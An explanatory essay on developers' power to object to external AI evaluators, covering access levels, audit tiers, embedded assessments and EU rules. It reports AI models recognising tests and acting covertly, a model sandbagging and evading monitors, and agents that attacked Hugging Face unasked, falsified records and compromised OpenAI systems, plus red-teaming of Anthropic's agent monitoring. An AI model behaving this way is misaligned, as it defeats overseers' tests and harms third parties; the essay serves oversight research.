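# Developers' right to object to external AI evaluators before access is granted

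## Who examines AI models and what say developers have

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, let some outsiders test those models and examine the companies' safety work. These external evaluators may be individual researchers or organisations, and admission rules determine which of them get access. The difficult case for any such rule arises when a developer objects to an evaluator someone has named. Someone must then decide whether to admit the evaluator anyway, appoint a substitute, or proceed with one fewer evaluator.

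At present, developers mostly decide who examines their models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say their field has no common standards for working with the companies they assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

A developer can have a good or bad reason for objecting that an evaluator might leak confidential information. An evaluator who also advises a competitor could disclose the developer's secrets. But a developer also has a strong incentive to raise this objection if it fears that an evaluator who found serious faults in its last model will find more in the next, shortly before launch.

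### The kinds of evaluator

Non-profits, commercial firms, government institutes and academics all examine AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a commercial evaluator. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty would test the safeguards of Anthropic's models and red-team them, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a government body, took part in a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, is an academic who works on AI evaluation. University researchers can do part of their work from outside, on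 usage credits that developers offer for safety research, and for them the developer's say may consist of granting or closing an account.

A developer's reasonable concerns depend on the kind of evaluator. Evaluation organisations often serve several developers, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models (the design of the underlying network) from METR's staff because they may also work for other companies. Accenture presents a different problem because it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. According to NPR, neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. That relationship could make an evaluator too lenient, and a developer has no motive to object to leniency. If only the developer may object,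 conflicts that favour it will go unchallenged, so someone else, such as a regulator or a rival evaluator, also needs the right to object.

### Forms of say, from weakest to strongest

A developer's say over who examines its model can range from a right to be heard to the power to refuse access. The examples in the table all use one hypothetical case, in which a public body wants a particular security researcher to help examine a new model.

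| Form of say | What the developer may do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Give its view of a candidate, which the appointing body may disregard | The developer writes that the researcher once advised a rival; the public body reads the letter and admits her. |
| Objection for cause | Ask for the exclusion of a named evaluator for a stated reason, on which someone other than the developer rules | The developer shows that she still advises the rival, and a panel replaces her. |
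| Limited peremptory objections | Exclude a fixed number of named evaluators without giving or proving a reason | The developer spends one of its two objections on her and explains nothing. |
| Approval right | Withhold consent as often as it likes; nobody enters without it | The public body proposes her and then four other people, and the developer turns down all five. |
| Free selection | Choose the evaluator itself | Her name never comes up, because the developer hires a firm it already knows. |
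| Refusal of all outsiders | Admit nobody | The developer announces that only its own staff will test the model. |

An objection for cause works only with a neutral decider, a person or body independent of both developer and evaluator. Nobody checks the developer's reasons for a peremptory objection or for its decisions under the stronger rights. An approval right has no cap on the number of refusals, so it amounts to an unlimited veto. Free selection is stronger still because the developer also draws up the list of candidates. Under an approval right, the developer can only accept or refuse candidates that others propose, and the appointing body can count and publish the refusals. A blanket ban excludes a whole class of evaluators, for instance by nationality or employer, and its widest form excludes all outsiders. It has no single place on this scale because a regulator may impose it as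 well as a developer.

A peremptory objection gives a developer more power when fewer candidates are qualified. If the rules call for a team of three, five candidates qualify and the developer has two objections, it can strike the two it likes least and in effect choose the whole team. With twenty qualified candidates, the same two objections leave eighteen for someone else to choose from. In general, with *n* candidates, *s* seats and *k* objections, the developer fixes the whole team when *n* − *k* = *s*, and leaves seats empty when *n* − *k* is smaller than *s*. Small pools are the realistic case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, writes in its report on third-party assessment that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. A rule-writer who copies an allowance of two or three objections from a field with hundreds of candidates may therefore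 give the developer an almost free choice of evaluators.

Leading developers have considerable say over who examines their models. The Frontier Model Forum describes member firms as engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which the developer judges. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts raise the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer can also have more than one form of control at once. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams it has let in, so it both chooses the organisations freely and can reject individuals. A rule that covers only one of these levels leaves the other to the developer, so an evaluator that can choose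 its own staff may still depend on the developer to select it.

### The parts of independence

Developers can influence an evaluation in more ways than by selecting the evaluator. Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent if evaluators can exercise their own judgement over methods and interpretation, and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Whether they can do so depends on who selects and pays them, who sets the scope, who controls publication and who decides on renewal. Different parties can hold these powers, so an evaluator may be independent in some respects but not others.

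An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access to their models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and NPR cites its statement that it takes no direct payment from AI companies. METR nevertheless disclosed that its work with unreleased models, together with computing power it does not fully pay for, gives it an incentive to keep relations with developers "cordial".

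An evaluation can be cut back even when nobody objects to the evaluator. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It received four, so it did a smaller assessment than it would have chosen. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the operating conditions of evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

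Adan and colleagues' study of African projects and joint government tests distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows Kenya running the models. Across the study's twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. The sample is small and drawn from published documents, and most of its cases concern scarce resources more than a developer's refusal, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that joining an evaluation team is enough to make an evaluator independent.

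Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A developer that can edit a report has less need to choose who writes it. Rule-writers who secure a firm right for reviewers to publish should therefore expect developers to press harder for a say in who the reviewers are.

Renewal may matter most for objection rights, because a developer with no right to object to an evaluator this year can instead decline to invite her back next year, and she knows this while writing her report. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even where nobody censors them. A rule that limits objections to stated causes restricts developers very little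 if they can refuse renewal for any reason, so the same limits have to apply when an evaluator's term ends.

### Why the moment before access matters

A developer can object to an evaluator at any time, but excluding her fully protects a secret only if she has not yet seen anything. An evaluator who has learned how a training method works will still know it after the company cancels her account and takes back her laptop. A confidentiality agreement lets the company seek a remedy after a leak, but by then a competitor may have the information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two kinds of material that the company cannot publish: information useful to malicious actors, and commercially sensitive facts, such as those about computing power and training.

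Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, and it treated both events as near-misses. The incidents give developers a fair reason to ask about security before granting access. They are a much weaker reason to let developers reject individuals, because the weakness was in an organisation's systems and would have existed whoever was on the team. The Frontier Model Forum asks that assessors show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it, and a developer can apply that condition to every candidate. It can also admit an evaluator but withhold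 one category of information, as Anthropic does with model architecture.

Excluding an evaluator before access is granted leaves little evidence for outsiders to examine. If a developer removes an evaluator halfway through, her notes and unfinished tests remain, and colleagues have seen what she was working on. If it redacts a finished report, readers can see that text is missing. But an evaluator who never got access has produced nothing, so no one can tell whether her substitute's findings are as good as hers would have been or much milder. Unless the rules require a record of objections, outsiders may not even learn that the developer objected.

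Evaluation teams are small enough that excluding one person matters. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The researchers spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. Excluding one of them would have removed a third of the team.

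Short testing periods add to the developer's power at this stage. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. If a neutral decider needs a week to rule on an objection, the objection uses up half or more of that period even if it fails. Even an objection for cause can then work like a peremptory one, unless the rules set a short deadline or pause the countdown to release during the review.

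### The pledges of September 2026

Developers had limited reason to care who tested their models while most outside testing meant sending inputs and reading outputs. Two promises in September 2026 changed that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier, on 12 September, a date confirmed by *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The essay committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry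 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates his pledge to 12 September too.

An evaluator on those terms can talk to staff and observe a model during training, so a developer risks far more by admitting the wrong person, and the public loses more if the developer excludes a suitable evaluator. In the sentence that makes the commitment, Amodei gives METR as an example of an evaluator but does not say who picks the team. He cites banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Regulators place those supervisors, however, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators in the agreements that followed.

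The omission bears on the purpose of the pledge. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as the remedy. If the developer also chooses the evaluators, it keeps an indirect influence over what they include and omit, though less than if it wrote the report itself.

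By November the proposal had moved from a promise towards law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements for legislation on frontier AI. Such a statute would have to either designate a body to appoint evaluators or let developers choose them, and specify what a developer may do if it objects to an evaluator.

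## What access each kind of evaluation needs

Rule-writers should decide what access an evaluator will have before anyone proposes a candidate, because access determines what an unsuitable person could take or damage. Suppose a candidate still advises one of the developer's rivals. That is a weak reason to exclude her if she will only send prompts to a model that goes on sale in three weeks, since she would learn little that the rival could not find out by opening an account on release day. It is a strong reason if she will spend three months inside the company reading its training code, because she could carry away methods that took years to develop.

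Agreeing on access before knowing who the evaluator will be also stops a developer from getting around a failed objection. Otherwise, the developer could admit the evaluator but give her less access than it would have given someone it preferred.

### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have.

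Evaluators with no access before release can test only the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, its rate limits may keep them from gathering enough samples, and any harm they find may already have happened. Black-box access before release lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. In this taxonomy it can also include checkpoints saved during training, "helpful-only" versions that never learned to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), and the ability to switch off the classifiers that filter dangerous inputs and outputs.

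Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. Evaluators may read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), observe some activations (the numerical states inside the network as it processes text), and change how the model picks its tokens. They may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Reading the probabilities makes testing more precise. If a model gives a dangerous one-token answer with a probability of 0.5%, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 200 attempts on average to see it, but one who can read the probabilities can detect it on the first attempt. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

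With white-box access, evaluators can view and change all of a model's activations and its gradients, which guide changes to its weights during training. They can also fine-tune the model towards an objective they choose and test the safety classifiers separately. Charnock and colleagues consider this level of access the most accurate basis for an evaluation and the most dangerous to the developer's secrets.

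Information about the model varies separately from access to it. The taxonomy has four types of information, each with three levels of disclosure.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, areas covered by fine-tuning | Share of dual-use material, and estimates of how much passed the filters | Full composition, methods of selection and synthesis, controlled searches of the data |
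| Deployment configuration | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings and sampling settings | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and measured performance of filters | Direct access to classifiers, safety datasets and internal access rules |

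A minimal disclosure can be just an assurance from the developer. In 2025, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report this assurance but could not check it.

Time restricts what evaluators can do with the other two aspects. In one to three weeks they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much before release that the version evaluators tested no longer represents the released one.

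More of one aspect of access can partly make up for less of another. A developer that wants to protect its training methods can offer deeper access to the model and less information about it, and a developer with a tight release date can provide token probabilities so that evaluators need fewer samples. This substitution has limits, because a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, may be very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

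### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily follow to meet duties under the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term. It recognises three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each.

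Access Level 1 (AL1), the lowest level, which they match to best practice, combines black-box access with mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. They consider it suitable for minor updates and for models that pose low systemic risk. But it also includes substantial information about safety mitigations, helpful-only versions of the model, and the power to switch off filters, so an evaluator would have a model that may help with a cyberattack. A developer's concerns about trade secrets therefore carry little weight at AL1, though its concerns about misuse may carry a lot.

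AL2 matches the state of the art and suits models with significantly greater capabilities than their predecessors. It adds token probabilities, the classifiers' responses, fine-tuning without content filters, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own evaluations, and control over sampling. It provides no more information about training data than AL1, because Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more.

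AL3 matches the Code's more innovative processes. It adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports, for an evaluation lasting more than 20 business days. The paper recommends considering AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. As of January 2026, it reported no known case of an external evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model, though it described AL2 as already feasible for developers.

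This mapping is an unofficial interpretation. Charnock and colleagues based it on public information, acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The levels are still useful to people writing rules because they list specific permissions that a contract can copy. A promise of "appropriate access" lets the developer decide what that means after it learns who the evaluator is.

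### What black-box tests miss

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for access beyond queries and outputs when the concern is that a model may deceive people or escape their control. The argument is based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well during the evaluation and badly after release.

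In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator limited to ordinary queries could not have run either experiment.

Reading a model's reasoning only partly shows whether it has recognised a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Another Anthropic method, which explains a model's internal states in words, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had mentioned none.

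Apollo therefore asks for access to at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a developer has a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants external evaluators to have an equivalent method. More generally, it argues that they should get whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that external evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

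Apollo's case for deeper access is convincing for tests of deception, but it gives no reason to require white-box access for every evaluation. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since deeper access would make its own work easier. The o3 experiments required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is much less than full access to activations and gradients. The Mythos Preview result better supports access to activations, but it comes from the developer's own analysis, which nobody outside the company could have repeated without the access Apollo is asking for.

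Evaluators cannot answer some questions from the finished model alone, however deep their access to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bad tendency may appear during training and then become hidden if the model learns to keep it out of its stated reasoning. During one phase of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model remarked on being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on the content of a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to disguise that reasoning. An evaluator who receives only the released model would not see that increase or that error.

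The following table matches seven questions with the least access likely to answer them. It draws on both Charnock papers, Apollo's proposals and the investigations described below.

| Question | Minimum access | What a lower level would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave in public use? | The public product or an ordinary API account, which lets software query the model | Published documents alone would leave the developer's account unchecked |
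| What dangerous things can it do with safeguards off? | Pre-release black-box access to a helpful-only version with filters disabled, ideally with fine-tuning | Evaluators could mistake a refusal for an inability |
| Does it underperform on purpose? | Raw chain of thought and fine-tuning, with activations where suspicion remains | A deliberately low score would look like the limit of the model's ability |
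| Does it know that it is being tested? | Raw chain of thought for awareness it states; activations and the ability to steer the model for awareness it does not | Good behaviour put on for the test would look genuine |
| Does training reward bad behaviour? | Checkpoints, a random sample of training environments and the developer's records from the run | The finished model may show no trace of what happened |
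| Would internal monitoring catch a misbehaving agent? | Live monitoring systems, the staff who run them and the records of past alerts | Reported detection rates would hide activity that nobody monitors |
| What happened in an incident? | Complete logs with raw reasoning, the staff involved and, if possible, the model itself | Evaluators would examine only the evidence the developer had selected |

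The requirement in the third row is becoming harder to meet. According to OpenAI's own tests, which Charnock and colleagues cite, its Astra model can strategically underperform when prompted to, and evade even monitors built to detect this. With a model like that, access to raw reasoning is a weaker safeguard than it was in 2025.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of whole companies. These levels describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's result, whereas the access levels above describe what an evaluator receives. The paper calls for company-wide audits because a good result for one system may mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor may find a flagship product well protected while an internal version of the same model runs with wider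 permissions and weaker controls.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system and limited internal information | Capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
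| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, computing records and interviews across several teams | Negligence, favourable results picked from many, practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs, material misstatements | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties |
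| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Active deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

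Each level also sets conditions on who does the auditing, and these limit how much say a developer can have. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods between jobs and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client's fees. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and the conclusions assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An unlimited right to reject auditors would weaken that assumption, because the developer could keep refusing until only compliant ones remained. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams, and the selection would not be independent if the developer had to approve them. Audits meant to detect more deception therefore have to give the developer less say over the auditors, even though deeper access gives it better reasons to object.

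Papers on evaluator access classify the same permissions differently. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind token probabilities in black-box access at AAL-1, whereas the access taxonomy places them in the grey-box category. Apollo treats access to activations as white-box, while the taxonomy includes access to some activations in the grey-box category. An admission rule should therefore list the specific permissions. Otherwise, a developer and an evaluator who agree on "grey-box access" may discover only after the evaluation begins that they meant different permissions.

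### The three channels of embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues' September paper sorts an embedded evaluator's sources of evidence into infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Direct access to infrastructure means working with the company's live monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain agents), training environments and internal models. This lets evaluators see how safeguards work together, including where one system hands over to another. It also exposes proprietary methods to them, and live tests may set off false alarms or disrupt the company's operations.

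Staff can explain how things work in practice. Evaluators may interview them, attend their meetings, watch demonstrations or read internal message channels, and so learn about undocumented shortcuts and worries. The developer has less control over what evaluators find out this way. Employees may also hold back, or move sensitive conversations where evaluators cannot see them.

Documents such as incident reports, agent logs and board minutes show what the company knew and how it reached its conclusions. Companies may be reluctant to share them because courts can sometimes compel disclosure of material that an outside reviewer holds. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining all three channels so that evaluators can check what staff tell them against the records, and the records against the running system. They also recommend that developers grant any further access evaluators request unless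 there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers share that reason with the evaluators.

The first two embedded assessments of frontier developers, both in 2026, used these channels very differently. In the first, METR (2026) sent one staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him what METR describes as substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and staff answered his questions throughout. METR mentions no refused requests, but the exercise covered only some of the company's systems, and the published findings do not cover how staff escalate and review alerts.

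Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in how much activity the monitoring covered and how reliably it recognised attacks. Anthropic patched some of them, one within a day. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report for its Opus 4.6 model. Rein expected the monitoring to catch a highly misaligned model eventually, probably within days or weeks, but not to catch every attack.

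Rein gave models 32 ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while a human specialist scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the system depended on "security by obscurity", meaning the agents' ignorance of its flaws. If so, the knowledge an evaluator gains from three weeks of finding those flaws is itself a security risk. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. People who never see the report cannot leak it, so this restriction answers most of the objections a developer might raise to Rein's colleagues.

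The second assessment was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the team as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and its own response.

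OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without authorisation, roughly 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and about $400,000 worth of free model use for analysis. The team spoke in depth with nine researchers. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and also closed to its own researchers. The team could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure either, but it could ask for more data and several times received it.

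The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. They believed their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified entries in some records, in small-scale experiments that were easy to spot. There was so much material that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and it sometimes took a while to notice their errors.

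The extra visits improved the findings. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team also learned that a recurring term it had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the misreading might have gone into the public report.

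Both assessments took place on the developer's premises, but only Rein could test the running systems himself. At OpenAI, the evidence came through documents and staff, and the company assembled the datasets. Working on site is therefore a poor guide to an evaluator's level of access, and either arrangement could satisfy an admission rule that promises "embedded" evaluators without listing the three channels. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had published its own proposal on the access that incident investigations need.

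### Safeguards and the reasons they remove

An objection to a person should succeed only if the risk remains after reasonable safeguards. The table pairs the risks of each kind of access with safeguards that the January taxonomy, Brundage and colleagues, and the embedded-assessment paper describe. The last column gives the reason that could still justify excluding someone.

| Access | What an unsuitable evaluator could take or damage | Safeguards | Reason for exclusion that may remain |
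|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, filters on | Early knowledge of an unreleased model | Temporary account, confidentiality agreement | Almost none |
| Black-box, safeguards off | Help with an attack; ways around the filters | Logged sessions, isolated test environment, secure storage of results | Evidence that this person would misuse dangerous output |
| Grey-box | The model's size and design, inferred from its probabilities; data that strips out safety training | Access through an API, session limits, monitoring for unusual queries | Current work for a rival, if the permitted tests would reveal the design |
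| White-box | Some parameters or even the weights; tampering with the model | Managed devices on site, or an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers; no copies off site | Evidence of dishonesty or of ties to someone seeking to steal the model |
| Internal documents | Training methods, known vulnerabilities, legally sensitive records | Reading room, least privilege, redaction, review of notes before they leave | A tie to a rival that would profit from the particular documents |
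| Live systems and staff | Unwritten know-how, secrets overheard by chance, disruption of operations | Separate workspace, escorts, tagged test traffic, cooling-off periods | Current work for a rival, or a refusal to accept a cooling-off period |

Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their task requires. Together with managed devices and a ban on copies, it protects well against file theft, because an evaluator using a company laptop in a locked room has few ways to remove files. Lawyers in American patent cases already inspect an opponent's source code on secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

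On-site work can be safer than remote access, which may require the developer to send credentials over the internet. Thieves can steal those credentials from an evaluator with weak security. If a developer objects to a METR employee because of the key stolen in March 2026, it can have her work on the developer's equipment, and the theft is then no reason to exclude her.

These measures protect files better than ideas, so if a candidate advises a rival, whether the developer has good grounds to object depends on the scope of the assessment. For a review of agent monitoring, the developer can keep training methods and model architecture out of her view and seat her away from the teams that work on them. For a review of training incentives, she has to examine the sensitive methods themselves, so the developer would have good grounds to object unless she gave up the consultancy and accepted a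 cooling-off period before working for any competitor.

Developers already accept some of this risk from their own staff. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may be free to move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator under a strict cooling-off rule could in some respects be less likely to transfer secrets than one of the developer's own engineers. If a developer lets hundreds of engineers see a document without restricting where they work next, a neutral decider should require a reason specific to the evaluator to withhold it from her.

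Whoever rules on security objections can test most of them by asking what the proposed evaluator could do, with every safeguard in place, that another qualified evaluator could not. An objection based on a current contract with a rival or a past breach of confidence concerns the person. If the developer can point only to the sensitivity of the material, it has shown a need for better safeguards, which should apply to whoever gets the job. The developer should also have to explain why it cannot provide a missing safeguard. Otherwise, it could create grounds for exclusion by declining to buy a laptop or set aside a room.

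### The evaluator's secrets

Evaluators also have material to protect. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train the model on them or adjust its filters to suit, and outsiders then learn very little from a good score. The measures that make it safe to admit an evaluator can also expose her material and spoil the test, even if nobody intends it. If she sends private questions through the developer's API, they remain on the developer's servers, and if the developer logs everything she does on its laptop, it records her methods.

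Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop evaluators from disclosing confidential information and stop the audited company from observing or influencing the tests. They cite comparable arrangements in food safety, medical devices and vehicle emissions. One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip in which a program can combine two parties' data without showing either party the other's. OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

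Until then, developers and evaluators have to rely mostly on contracts. The developer could log which systems an evaluator opened, when, and how much data she moved, while a third party holds the content of her tests and releases it only if there is evidence of misuse. This would protect the developer against theft and keep the questions usable for the next model. Some tests will lose their secrecy anyway. METR expected the attack examples and the small test set from Rein's exercise to help Anthropic improve its monitoring, which is a good use for them but makes them poorly suited to a later surprise test. Apollo Research has proposed, according to the embedded-assessment paper, that developers in early pilots could run the evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints, which would keep the training process private but also give the developers the tests.

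The same protection should apply at the admission stage. A developer vetting a candidate has reason to ask about her employers, her security record and the kinds of tool she will use, but no comparable need to see her test plan. If it could demand the plan before deciding whether to object, it would learn which weaknesses she meant to look for and could exclude her to avoid a particular test while giving another reason.

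## What AI laws say about choosing and refusing evaluators

By late 2026, the European Union and several American states had laws on outside evaluation of AI, and members of Congress had proposed more. Under most of the enacted laws, the developer either hires the evaluator itself or has no duty to undergo an evaluation, so it can refuse an evaluator without a formal objection. The main exception is an evaluation by the European Commission, which can appoint an expert of its choosing to examine a model.

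### Evaluations by the European Commission

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, took effect on 2 August 2026. It allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The office may also evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act if the developer has supplied insufficient information. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

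Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Article 92 does not mention experts in connection with this dialogue. A developer could still use it to warn the Office about an expert it expects the Commission to appoint, but the Office is not required to hold the dialogue.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules on experts. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission picks the experts. It may call for expressions of interest, keep a standing list of those who respond, and appoint people from that list without a further procedure. It may also hire experts through EU procurement rules or appoint members of its scientific panel directly.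 The panel had 60 members when the Commission announced it on 1 June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes that each member makes a public declaration of interests. A developer can therefore check panel members for conflicts long before an evaluation begins.

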